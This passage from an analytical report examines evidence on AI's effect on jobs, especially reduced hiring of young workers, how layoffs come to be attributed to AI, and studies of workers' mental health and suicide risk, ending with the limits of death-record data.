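| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

If young workers in the exposed occupations had kept pace with their peers, every 100 jobs they held would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19% fewer. The gap opened because firms hired fewer people, not because 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job, and this likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the others. Many young people presumably found work elsewhere, since total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%.

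Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. The main difficulty in isolating AI's effect is education. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, the fall was 8 points, with an interval from a fall of 19 to a rise of 3. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment for education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

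The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic. But that earlier difference had disappeared by November 2022, and the new gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

The best reason to think AI is involved is that the decline depends on how people use it, which high interest rates would not explain. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly ask the AI model Claude to do tasks for them. There was no such pattern in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do tasks themselves, and employment for workers over 40 rose slightly there.

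Base pay did not fall noticeably in the exposed occupations, so these records show little sign of skills losing value while people keep their jobs. But the records cover only full-time employees and would not include an illustrator whose clients now pay half her old fee.

Evidence from other countries also points to reduced hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Contract terminations fell too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo also found that firms had adjusted mainly by hiring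 less rather than displacing existing workers. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, cites similar results on young people's hiring in Britain.

Canadian results are more mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. A second Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. But the Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen more in highly exposed occupations since 2019. Workers in those occupations lost or left jobs about as often as others, but those who were unemployed had more difficulty finding new ones.

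A general hiring slump could explain much of this. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in unemployment among young Canadians to weak hiring. Teenagers were the worst affected, and their unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. AI is unlikely to be the main cause of their difficulties, because most working teenagers serve customers in shops and restaurants, and language models can do little of that work. A hiring slump would also hurt graduates, and more than it hurt older workers, because nearly all graduates need to find a job.

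AI has probably taken away some entry-level jobs, but it has not yet taken away jobs that people already hold on a large scale. DG Trésor, the economic department of the French finance ministry, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because few firms had adopted it and too little time had passed.

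### What an exposure score measures

Researchers rarely know which employers have replaced which workers with AI, so they use exposure scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took theirs mainly from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who started with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. People and the language model GPT-4 then rated each task. A task scored 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average over its tasks. For example, if five of a translator's ten tasks score 1, two score 0.5 and three score 0, the occupation scores 0.6.

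A score of 0.6 describes translators' tasks and does not mean that AI will replace 60% of translators. Suppose that AI halves the time a translation takes and that agencies lower their prices to match. If clients then order twice as many pages, agencies need as many translators as before, but if clients order only 20% more, agencies need 40% fewer. The score is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure client demand. It also doesn't account for whether the law requires a person to sign the document or whether the agency has bought the software.

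The payroll records show the same thing. Workers in their forties had the same exposure scores as their 24-year-old colleagues, but their employment grew.

Scores based on GPT-4 are also out of date. OpenAI released that model in 2023, and AI systems can now do many tasks that raters would have scored 0 at the time. If the ranking of occupations has changed too, some workers in the "least exposed" group are in fact exposed, and the true gap between the groups may be larger than the measured one.

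The Anthropic Economic Index, the source of the data on Claude, avoids some of these problems by counting what people actually ask Claude to do. But it covers only one company's product, and a question about bookkeeping may come from a student or a shop owner rather than a bookkeeper's employer. The studies of industrial robots had better data on this, because they counted the machines that firms in each industry had installed. Findings about "exposure to robots" and "exposure to AI" are therefore different kinds of evidence.

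### How a layoff comes to be blamed on AI

The most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November 2026 and 692,510 for the year so far. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts (28%) and 142,393 of the year's cuts (21%) to AI, according to CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site. They have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since Challenger began tracking it as a reason in 2023.

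American employers have laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people a month in recent years, so the cuts attributed to AI in 2026 amount to less than 1% of all layoffs.

The figures are also erratic. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), AI accounted for 7% of announced cuts in January, 40% in May, about 3% in October and 28% in November. AI cannot have become so much less useful to employers between May and October, so a few large announcements probably explain most of the movement. May and November together accounted for 42% of the year's total.

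Some employers may also be giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway. Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, while all announced cuts fell by 41%. More than half of that fall came from government agencies, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025, but other employers also announced roughly a quarter fewer cuts. If AI were adding many layoffs, we would expect the total to rise unless other causes had become much rarer. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, as saying that labor data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

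Companies can benefit from attributing layoffs to AI. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced nearly 4,000 job cuts, close to half its staff, and emphasized AI as a reason. ForkLog reported that Block's shares rose 20% that day. Investors may treat the same cuts as bad news if a company blames weak sales or admits that it hired too many people. Firms that sell AI products have another reason to credit AI, because doing so promotes what their products can do.

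Employers also have reasons not to blame AI for job cuts, because doing so may anger customers, frighten the staff they want to keep, and attract the attention of unions and politicians. The most common effect of AI so far is that firms stop recruiting juniors, which hardly appears in Challenger's figures because firms do not have to announce it. Some announced cuts may also never involve a dismissal. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which leaves time for many people to retire or resign.

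Government records do not reliably show which layoffs AI caused. Under the federal WARN Act, employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, and some states have stricter versions. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports that these notices include more than 4,000 layoffs due in December 2026. The federal law does not require employers to say whether AI was the cause. New York State added a question about AI and automation to its form in 2025, but press reports during the first year found that no employer had answered yes. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a law that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

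An employer's explanation for a job loss may matter for research on self-harm even when it is wrong. Someone whose manager blames AI, when the real reason was a lost contract, may conclude that looking for similar work is pointless.

### A factory closure and AI, point by point

Losing work to AI differs from a typical factory closure in at least six ways that could affect the risk of suicide.

| | Typical factory closure | AI so far |
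|---|---|---|
| Timing | Everyone loses the job within months | Firms hire fewer people over several years |
| People | Established workers, often men | Mostly people aged 22 to 25, and women are more exposed on average |
| Place | One town | Wherever people do office work |
| Next job | Similar work may exist elsewhere | Similar work may be shrinking everywhere |
| Resources | Some savings and benefits, often no degree | Little savings, often a degree and student debt |
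| Explanation | The whole plant closed | A machine can do the work, or another applicant got the job |

**Timing** suggests less risk from AI than from earlier job loss. Suicide among Danish men who lost their jobs when their workplace closed rose most in the year of the closure, and a gradual fall in hiring involves no comparable shock. But a long search for work can also do harm. Royer and Tapp report that young Canadians in longer-term unemployment can now be out of work for almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023.

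The harm from a bad start may also appear much later. Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter found that Americans who entered the labor market during the deep recession of the early 1980s had higher death rates from their late thirties onward, mainly from heart disease, lung cancer, liver disease and drug overdoses. Suicide was not among the causes they identified, so the study is evidence that being shut out of good first jobs can shorten lives, but not that it raises the risk of suicide.

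Age probably makes little difference to the baseline suicide rate, since American rates are similar at ages 25 to 34 and 45 to 54. Sex matters more, because the same proportional rise in risk adds about four times as many deaths among men as among women. A group with more women would therefore have fewer additional deaths if the proportional rise were the same for both sexes. It is unclear whether it is, because the best closure study covered only men and the evidence on unemployed women is imprecise.

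**Where jobs are lost** could make AI job loss either less or more harmful than earlier job loss. If AI job losses are spread across a whole country, no single town loses most of its wages at once, so shops and clinics are more likely to survive. That suggests fewer additional deaths among the neighbors of people who lose work; such deaths probably occurred in American counties with many robots. But people could not escape the losses by moving, as they can when one town loses its factory.

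Some places could still lose work the way factory towns did. Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health*, point out that many poorer countries depend on customer support, accounting and IT work outsourced by richer ones. If companies in rich countries gave that work to AI, a city built around call centers could lose much of its income within a few years, and its government might have little money for benefits.

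The strongest reason to expect more risk from AI than from earlier job loss is that people may find it harder to get similar work afterwards. American suicides rose with mass layoffs, after which similar work is hard to find, but did not rise in 2020, when most unemployed people expected to get their old jobs back. Christopher Huckfeldt also found that lasting earnings losses after a layoff fall mostly on people who have to move to a lower-skilled occupation.

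In earlier waves of automation, the economy created other jobs that machines could not do. Occhipinti and colleagues report that the share of Australians in non-routine mental work, such as management and technical jobs, rose by 12 percentage points between 1986 and 2022. AI can now do much of this work too, so displaced office workers may not find comparable jobs. This is still a concern about the future, because American employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations is growing. An experienced accountant who loses a job today has a reasonable chance of finding another in accounting.

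**Education, savings and health cover** vary widely among the people AI affects. Graduates have been relatively safe in the past. The rise in American deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide was mainly among people without degrees, and occupational decline in Sweden did little harm to the best-paid workers. But those graduates could still find employers who would pay for their education, and AI may reduce how much employers will pay for it. Americans who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits, although young adults can stay on a parent's health insurance until they turn 26.

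Clerical workers are probably in a worse position than graduates. In work described by Brookings, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre combined workers' exposure to AI with their ability to adapt, which depends on their savings, age, other skills and the jobs available nearby. They found that most highly exposed Americans are fairly well placed to adapt, but about 6.1 million are not. Most of these work in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86% are women. In their savings and chances of finding a new job, they are more like laid-off factory workers than like young programmers.

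**Stigma** may be lower when a machine takes the job, according to experiments that asked people about being replaced by robots. But most young people affected by AI have not been visibly replaced. Graduates receive individual rejections, often for jobs that somebody else got, and rarely find out whether AI was the reason. Men became more depressed after layoffs, in which the employer chose whom to dismiss, than after closures, in which everyone lost their job. Rejection is more like a layoff because the employer chooses whom to turn down, which suggests more risk.

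The comparison with factory workers is much closer for some people than for others. American insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026, the most in any month on record, and insurers were among the companies that cited AI. A 52-year-old claims handler whose employer replaces her department with software, for example, loses her job on a particular date after many years of steady work, as the Danish men did, though she may find it harder to get the same kind of job again. The closure studies probably apply to her with little adjustment. They are a much weaker guide to a 23-year-old who has sent out 200 applications, because that person has not lost a job.

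### A simulated tipping point

If AI eventually displaces many established workers, the closure studies will apply to far more people. Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement*, simulated how that could happen, using Australian data. Their main variable is the ratio of AI capital to labor, meaning how much AI the economy uses for each unit of human work. In the simulation, even a moderate rise in this ratio could have the following effects by mid-2050:

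- Labor underutilization, which includes people who have some work but want more of it, would double.
- Disposable income per person would fall by 26% (interval 20.6% to 31.8%).
- Consumption would fall by 21% (interval 13.6% to 28.3%).

New jobs would have to appear at 10.8 times the current rate to prevent the fall in income. Above some threshold in the ratio, even very fast job creation could not stop consumption from falling.

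The threshold comes from a feedback loop. When firms use a little more AI, each worker produces more, prices fall, and people can buy more, so firms may hire. But when firms replace many workers, household income falls and people buy less. Businesses that have never used AI then lose customers and dismiss staff too, which reduces spending again. The threshold is the point where the second process outweighs the first.

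This depends heavily on who receives the money that firms save on wages. As an illustration with invented numbers, much cruder than the simulation, suppose that workers receive 60% of all income and spend 90% of it, while owners receive 40% and spend half. Out of every $100 of income, people spend $74, and investment and government supply the other $26 of demand. If AI reduces the workers' share to 50%, people spend only $70 of every $100, and the same $26 from other sources can support a total income of only about $87. Income falls by 13% although the economy could produce as much as before. Income would not fall if the owners also spent 90% of their income, or if the government taxed them and paid the money to displaced workers.

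The simulation also depends on AI replacing workers more than it helps them. Occhipinti and colleagues argue that AI will be able to do many of the new jobs too, so employers will have less reason to create them for people. The American payroll data only partly support this, because employment fell where AI did the task for the worker and held up where it assisted. AI systems have become much more capable since the two papers appeared, which makes widespread replacement more plausible, but employment data for 2026 do not yet show it.

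Occhipinti and colleagues also assume that there is a limit to how much people want to buy. If people keep finding new things to buy as prices fall, as they have for two centuries, firms could use far more AI before reaching the threshold. The paper also expects interest-rate cuts and temporary stimulus to work less well than usual, because frightened households would save the money and firms would not invest. Saving the money is plausible for a one-off payment but less so for a permanent income.

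The published intervals cover uncertainty within the model but not the chance that one of these assumptions is wrong. The simulation is therefore best read as a description of the conditions under which AI could cause lasting mass unemployment rather than a forecast.

Occhipinti and colleagues cite unemployment as a risk factor for suicide, but their main results cover work, income and spending and do not include an estimate of suicides. They expect mental health to suffer mainly because of financial hardship. If they are right, governments could prevent much of the harm by replacing the lost income, which would also keep up the spending that other people's jobs depend on.

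## What studies of AI and workers' mental health have found

So far, researchers have mostly studied workers who use AI and still have a job. On average, their mental health seems to be about the same as that of other workers. This is some reassurance about working with AI, but weak evidence about losing work to it.

### Exposed occupations in Germany

The longest study, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025), covers 2000 to 2020. It compared German workers in occupations with more and less exposure to AI, before and after firms began to adopt it. It found no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health. If anything, the general health of the more exposed workers improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding.

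An earlier version, Giuntella, König and Stella's *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (2023), gave slightly worse results. It measured exposure using workers' own reports. In 2020, a long-running German household survey asked employees how often they used five kinds of digital system at work, such as programs that recognize speech or process text. The researchers calculated how common weekly use was in each occupation and counted occupations above the median as exposed. They classified each person by the first occupation the survey recorded, so people who changed jobs because of AI stayed in their original group. The sample was about 16,000 people who had started work before 2000.

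The method compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. Exposed and unexposed workers followed similar trends until 2015, around the time German firms began adopting AI in larger numbers. After that, exposed workers' life satisfaction fell by 0.04 standard deviations relative to the others, about 13% of the fall associated with unemployment. They also worried more about their job security and finances. But they were no more likely to have a depression diagnosis, and their anxiety and general mental health did not measurably change.

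An average this small could hide a larger effect on some people. Only about 10% of German firms used AI even in 2021, which means many "exposed" workers must never have used it. If a quarter of exposed workers did, and AI affected only them, their life satisfaction would have fallen by 0.16 standard deviations, about half the effect of unemployment. The same adjustment changes the mental health result little, because those estimates were close to zero.

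The data end two years before ChatGPT came out. By the later years, the sample also contained only middle-aged and older workers, so it left out the younger workers employers have stopped hiring.

### People who use AI in their jobs

In later surveys, workers report directly whether they use AI. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, analyzed a 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish employees. About 9% used AI in their own work, and 71% said their workplace did not use it at all. AI users were more satisfied with their jobs than people in workplaces without AI, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for occupation, education, health and other characteristics, the gap shrank to 0.05 points, which could be due to chance. Managers and professionals use AI the most and tend to have more satisfying jobs anyway.

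Bryson and colleagues warn that they may have had too few AI users to detect an effect. Their standard error implies an interval from about −0.04 to 0.14 points, so a large average fall in job satisfaction is unlikely. The warning applies more to heavy users, since only 99 people said it was totally true that AI was essential to their work. The study also adjusted for self-rated health, which would hide any harm that AI did by making people less healthy.

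The same survey asked people whether technology might soon replace their work, and 7.9% said yes in 2018 and 7.8% in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because people answered in person in 2018 and online in 2023. In 2023, about 15.5% of AI users said yes, compared with 13.0% of people whose colleagues used AI and 5.4% of people in workplaces without it. Some of that difference must come from the kinds of jobs people in these groups do.

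People who felt threatened in 2018 were no more likely than others to change occupation or return to education over the next five years. They were also no more likely to become unemployed, except in the pandemic year of 2020. So, at least in Finland, fear of replacement was a poor predictor of job loss. Those who felt threatened were still less satisfied with their jobs, whether or not their workplace used AI.

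Dang and Huynh (2026), in *AI and Stress*, also used Finnish survey data but found harm. Using AI at work raised the probability that a worker reported stress by 4.4 percentage points, or about a quarter, which implies a rise from roughly 17% to 22%. They used propensity score matching, which pairs each AI user with a non-user who was equally likely to use AI, based on recorded characteristics. Like the weighting in the Danish closure study, this method cannot remove unrecorded differences. For example, managers may give AI tools first to the staff who are already the busiest.

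Dang and Huynh attribute the stress to heavier work. AI users did more unpaid work and were more intensely absorbed in their work, but they felt no less secure in their jobs. If this explanation is right, the study is evidence about overwork rather than about losing work. It also conflicts less than it first appears to with the other Finnish study, in which Bryson and colleagues found that AI users were more engaged in their work, especially those who relied on AI most. Their measure of engagement included feeling happy when deep in a task. A programmer who works late because an AI tool makes the project more interesting could be both more engaged and more stressed.

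In Germany, by contrast, Koch and Lodefalk (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress* that AI and robots were associated with less stress among workers. This combined result may not hold for AI alone, because a robot that lifts heavy parts changes a job very differently from a program that drafts emails.

The most favorable results come from surveys that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran in seven countries in early 2022. In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Nakavachara (2025) analyzed answers from employees of manufacturing and financial firms that had adopted AI. AI users were 12.8 percentage points more likely than non-users to say that AI had improved mental health at work. Workers born between 1981 and 1996 gained the most. Those born in 1997 or later enjoyed their jobs more but reported no clear gain in mental health.

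This evidence is weaker than it seems, because AI users judged their own mental health, while non-users judged that of their colleagues. The analysis also combines "worsened", "no effect" and "don't know" into a single category, so it measures only whether people reported an improvement. Suppose that 60% of users said AI had improved their mental health and 30% said it had made it worse, while 45% of non-users said it had helped and the rest didn't know. The study would report a gain of 15 points, even though 30% of users felt worse.

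Studies also differ in what they count as AI. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a 2026 study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, counted both AI tools and software that assigns tasks and tracks workers. It found that exposure to these systems was weakly associated with lower financial security and life satisfaction. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm and an analyst who uses a chatbot to write reports may both count as exposed, but the effects on them probably differ.

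### AI use in general

In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025 about their use of AI for any purpose. They measured depressive symptoms with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 27. Daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI, after adjustment for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. The odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher among daily users.

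This association is not good evidence that AI at work makes people depressed. Symptoms were significantly associated with personal use, but not with use for work or school. People who used AI several times a day also had slightly lower symptom scores than people who used it once a day, although we would expect the opposite if more use did more harm. Depressed people may turn to chatbots more often for company or advice, and Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit this explanation just as well.

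In a second paper, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI use came before depressive symptoms. They analyzed surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 as an emulated trial, which uses observational data to imitate a randomized trial. Researchers group people by what they were already doing at the start, weight the groups to make them comparable, and then compare what happens next. This study compared people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less.

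The frequent users' scores changed by 0.18 points less than the others', with an interval from −0.94 to 0.59. This rules out an increase as large as the 1-point gap in the first survey, so most of that gap probably did not come from a few months of AI use.

Two things limit this conclusion. Only 16.3% of the 19,099 participants answered the follow-up survey, and people who had become depressed may have been less likely to answer it. The study also measured change after the first survey, so it would miss any harm AI had done before then to people who had already been using it for a year.

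### Who is missing from these studies

None of these studies follows people who lost their jobs to AI.

| Study | People and years | Main result | Does it identify people who lost work to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giuntella and colleagues | German workers, 2000–2020 | No sizeable harm | No |
| Bryson and colleagues | Finnish employees, 2023 | No clear link with job satisfaction | No, it covers only employees |
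| Dang and Huynh | Finnish workers | More stress | No, it covers people using AI at work |
| Nakavachara | Employees in seven countries, 2022 | AI users more often reported better mental health | No, it covers only employees |
| Perlis and colleagues, survey | US adults, 2025 | More depressive symptoms among daily users | No |
| Perlis and colleagues, emulated trial | US adults, 2024–2025 | No clear effect on symptoms | No |

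Surveys of employees can even make a harmful change look beneficial. Suppose that 20 of a firm's 100 workers are under severe stress. The firm adopts AI and dismisses ten people, five of whom were among the stressed. The next survey finds 15 stressed workers out of 90, so the rate of stress appears to have fallen from 20% to 17%, although nobody feels better and the ten who lost their jobs may feel much worse.

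The German panel and the American surveys include people without jobs but do not record whether AI was the reason. Few people in Germany can have lost work to AI by 2020, so their outcomes would barely change an average over thousands of workers.

Searches of PubMed (the main index of medical research), preprints and the news in December 2026 found no study of suicide or self-harm among people displaced by AI. The searches could have missed a small study that used different terms or was in another language, but reviews of the field have the same gap. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a 2026 review, describes job loss as one of the harms that researchers mention most often. Its evidence comes from workers who fear that AI will replace them and from research on unemployment in general.

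### Interviews with displaced IT workers

The closest thing to direct evidence is an interview study from India, *Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals* (Sharma, Deb and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 12 men and 12 women aged 25 to 45 in four large cities. Some had lost their jobs, while others had moved to lower-skilled work or were "on the bench", meaning still employed but without a project.

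Nearly all the workers described shock, disbelief or anger, and many felt betrayed by employers who had promised that AI would help them. Many lost confidence in themselves, lay awake worrying whether anyone would need their skills again, or stopped talking to former colleagues. Some drank or watched television for weeks, while others trained for new roles. A minority came to see the change as an opportunity, including one programmer who had moved into data science and felt more relevant than before.

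Some of these accounts are evidence against the conclusion Granulo and colleagues drew from their experiments, that being replaced by a machine hurts self-esteem less than being replaced by a person. The Indian workers did compare themselves with colleagues who had kept their jobs or were posting certificates from AI courses. One woman wondered whether she had not been as sharp as the others. The experiments may not have captured what happens when some colleagues adapt and others do not.

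The researchers recruited some participants through other participants, so the interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. They also interviewed nobody who had lost a job for reasons unrelated to AI, so we cannot tell whether AI made the experience worse than an ordinary layoff. They did not measure depression, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A panel of 20 experts approved the themes, but this shows only that the themes seemed plausible to people who already study or manage this kind of distress.

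Sharma and colleagues also write that job loss caused by technology may be more distressing than a traditional layoff because it seems permanent. They cite a review of how employers use algorithms to control workers and an essay predicting AI's effects on firms and society. Neither compared the distress of people displaced in different ways, so the idea is reasonable but remains a hypothesis.

### "AI replacement dysfunction"

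In *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, McNamara and Thornton (2025) of the University of Florida propose that name for an "intense and persistent fear of job loss or personal obsolescence" that interferes with daily life. They expect patients to report anxiety, insomnia, hopelessness and a lost sense of professional identity, usually without another psychiatric disorder that would explain the symptoms. The paper contains no data on patients, and McNamara and Thornton say they are predicting how the condition will appear. They also say clinicians should first rule out other causes.

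McNamara and Thornton also propose a questionnaire with five statements, such as "I feel that my skills are becoming obsolete due to new technologies." People rate each statement from 0 to 4, and a total of 10 or more may indicate a problem. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the questionnaire. To validate it, researchers would have to show that people who score 10 or more are more impaired than people who score lower, and that the score provides information that existing measures of depression and anxiety don't.

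People could easily reach the cutoff of 10 because of accurate beliefs rather than symptoms. A translator whose agency is replacing its staff with software might reasonably give 4 to the statement about AI replacing her job, 4 to the one about obsolete skills, and 2 to the one about having trouble imagining a meaningful career. She would reach 10 even if she slept well and enjoyed her life. None of the five statements is about suicidal thoughts, so a clinician would still need to ask about them when a patient scores low. The PHQ-9 includes a question about suicidal thoughts and has been tested for decades.

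There is only modest evidence that anxiety about AI is a separate condition. McNamara and Thornton cite a 2025 study as showing that using AI at work is associated with anxiety and depression. This appears to be the study of 217 Romanian adults that *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a 2026 psychiatric review, describes. According to the review, the study measured stress about technology, which accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety and 10% in depressive symptoms. The study surveyed people only once, so the link may arise because anxious people find new technology more stressful. The review concludes that anxiety about AI is better understood as a source of stress than as a separate diagnosis.

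The idea received wide press coverage in February 2026. *Devastating Psychological Impacts*, a post on the blog of Cureus, the journal that published the paper, calls the paper a "study" but says the condition is still a proposed framework. McNamara is looking for a research project to build the evidence. Until there is some, the proposal is most useful as a reminder for clinicians to ask patients about their work. A new label could do harm if it led someone to treat depression as a career problem.

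### Reports of suicides among Indian technology workers

Several news reports have linked AI to suicides among technology workers in India, and most draw on an investigation by the news site Rest of World. *Death of an Indian tech worker*, a summary by the GoodElectronics network, which campaigns on working conditions in the electronics industry, gives the main figure as 227 reported suicides between 2017 and 2025. It describes AI-driven layoffs and an intense work culture as the background to these deaths.

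Journalists must have learned of only a small fraction of the suicides among India's technology workers. They reported 227 in nine years, in an industry that employs more than 5 million people, or about 0.5 a year for every 100,000 workers. India's National Crime Records Bureau recorded an average of 468 suicides a day in 2022, or about 12 a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about 5,400 technology workers would have died by suicide over the nine years. Their true rate may well be lower than the national one, but it is very unlikely to be 24 times lower. As with the New York taxi drivers, a rise in reports therefore need not mean that more workers died.

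The bureau's official statistics group deaths by broad occupation, such as salaried employees of private firms, and do not separate technology workers. Futurism's *Becoming Redundant*, another account of the investigation, says that the lack of clear government data makes it impossible to tell whether suicide is more common in the industry. The experts Rest of World interviewed were nonetheless very alarmed about technology workers' mental health.

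The dates also make AI an unlikely explanation for many of these deaths, because almost six of the nine years had passed when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, published similar reports of suicides during an earlier round of layoffs in the city of Pune. Job insecurity may have contributed to distress in both periods, but generative AI cannot have caused that insecurity in the earlier one.

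Long hours are also common in the industry. According to GoodElectronics' summary, a quarter of technology workers work more than 70 hours a week, although the legal limit is 48, and 83% suffer from burnout. British Safety Council's *Tech trouble* lists performance pressure, long hours, competition between firms and fear of redundancy as sources of strain. The Star's *The end of 'easy' IT jobs?* (2026) attributes recent job losses to cost-cutting as well as to AI.

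Reports of individual cases usually mention several difficulties. The American Bazaar described one case in which Indian media linked a man's long unemployment to AI-related job cuts in the United States. He was also estranged from relatives who might have supported him emotionally and financially. Reporters rarely have access to medical records, so an illness such as depression may go unmentioned, and families may not know about debts. Nobody can tell from such a report what would have happened if the person had kept their job or lost it for another reason.

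Adding more cases would not solve this problem without a comparison group. Sharma and colleagues cite a survey in which 68% of Indian white-collar workers feared that AI could automate their jobs within five years. If 68% of the technology workers who died had also had this fear, it would have been no more common among them than among the workers surveyed, and there would be no sign that it raised the risk. To find out whether this fear, long hours or debt raises the risk, researchers would need a case-control study of technology workers.

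## Why an effect on suicide is hard to measure

Researchers would have to start from death records to find out whether AI raises the risk of suicide among technology workers or anyone else, but these records contain little about a person's work. They also arrive late and miss some suicides. Even with perfect records, suicide is so rare that a large increase in risk among people who lost work to AI could add too few deaths to detect.

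### One death, from certificate to statistics

Suppose a bookkeeper in Seattle loses his job in March, when his employer starts using AI for the accounts, and dies in September. A medical examiner decides whether the death was a suicide, an accident or something else, which can require an autopsy, laboratory tests or an investigation of the scene. If the evidence is unclear, the examiner may record the intent as undetermined. The state registers the death and sends the record to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the part of the CDC that compiles national figures. According to NCHS's *Quarterly Provisional Estimates for Selected Indicators of Mortality, 2022–Quarter 4, 2023*, about 5% of records arrive with the cause still pending, and most of these are deaths from external causes such as accidents and suicide.

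These steps take longer for suicides than for most deaths. *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death* (Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen, 2025) compared early counts of deaths in 2023 with the final counts. Four weeks after a death, NCHS had 85% of all records ready for analysis but only 33% of suicide records. The share for suicides was 78% at eight weeks and did not reach 95% until week 19. A researcher counting mid-September suicides in mid-December would therefore miss about one in ten, and could mistake the gap for a fall in suicides.

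Misclassification is a more lasting problem than delay, because a misclassified suicide may never be counted. Snowdon (2025), in *Hidden suicides*, describes suicides that officials record as accidents, deaths of undetermined intent or deaths from unknown causes. In Sweden, 70% to 75% of deaths of undetermined intent later turned out to be suicides, while an Israeli study put the figure at about 11%. Within the United States, some offices class 1% of fatal drug poisonings as undetermined and others as many as 85%.

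Meda, Angelozzi and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 studies in *How many people die by suicide each year?* and estimated that official figures miss 17.9% of suicides worldwide and 11.5% in high-income countries. They conclude that about a million people die by suicide each year, not the 727,000 the WHO estimates. Their total is probably too high. The WHO already corrects for misclassified deaths in countries with poor records, so Meda and colleagues may have corrected for some deaths twice.

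If officials missed 11.5% of suicides in every group, the ratio of suicide rates between displaced workers and others would not change, though researchers would have fewer deaths to analyze. But a medical examiner who knows that someone had just lost a job may be more likely to classify an unclear death as a suicide. If officials recognized 95% of suicides among displaced workers and 85% among others, displaced workers would appear to have a 12% higher risk even if job loss had no effect on suicide.

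A change in the rules for recording suicides can also look like a change in suicide risk. In mid-2018, the standard of proof for a suicide verdict in England and Wales dropped from "beyond reasonable doubt" to "the balance of probabilities". Snowdon reports that the rate of deaths recorded as intentional rose by 19% between 2013 and 2022, from 7.14 to 8.50 per 100,000, while the rate of undetermined deaths fell by half. The official British figure, which adds the two together, rose by only about 3%.

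### What the certificate leaves out

A death certificate gives only the person's usual occupation, generally as a relative describes it, so the bookkeeper's would probably still list "bookkeeper" even if he had been driving a delivery van since June. It would not include his employer, the date he lost the job or the reason he lost it.

The CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System has more detail because it draws on police and coroners' reports, which may mention a recent problem at work. But it covers only people who died, so it cannot show how common such problems are among people who did not.

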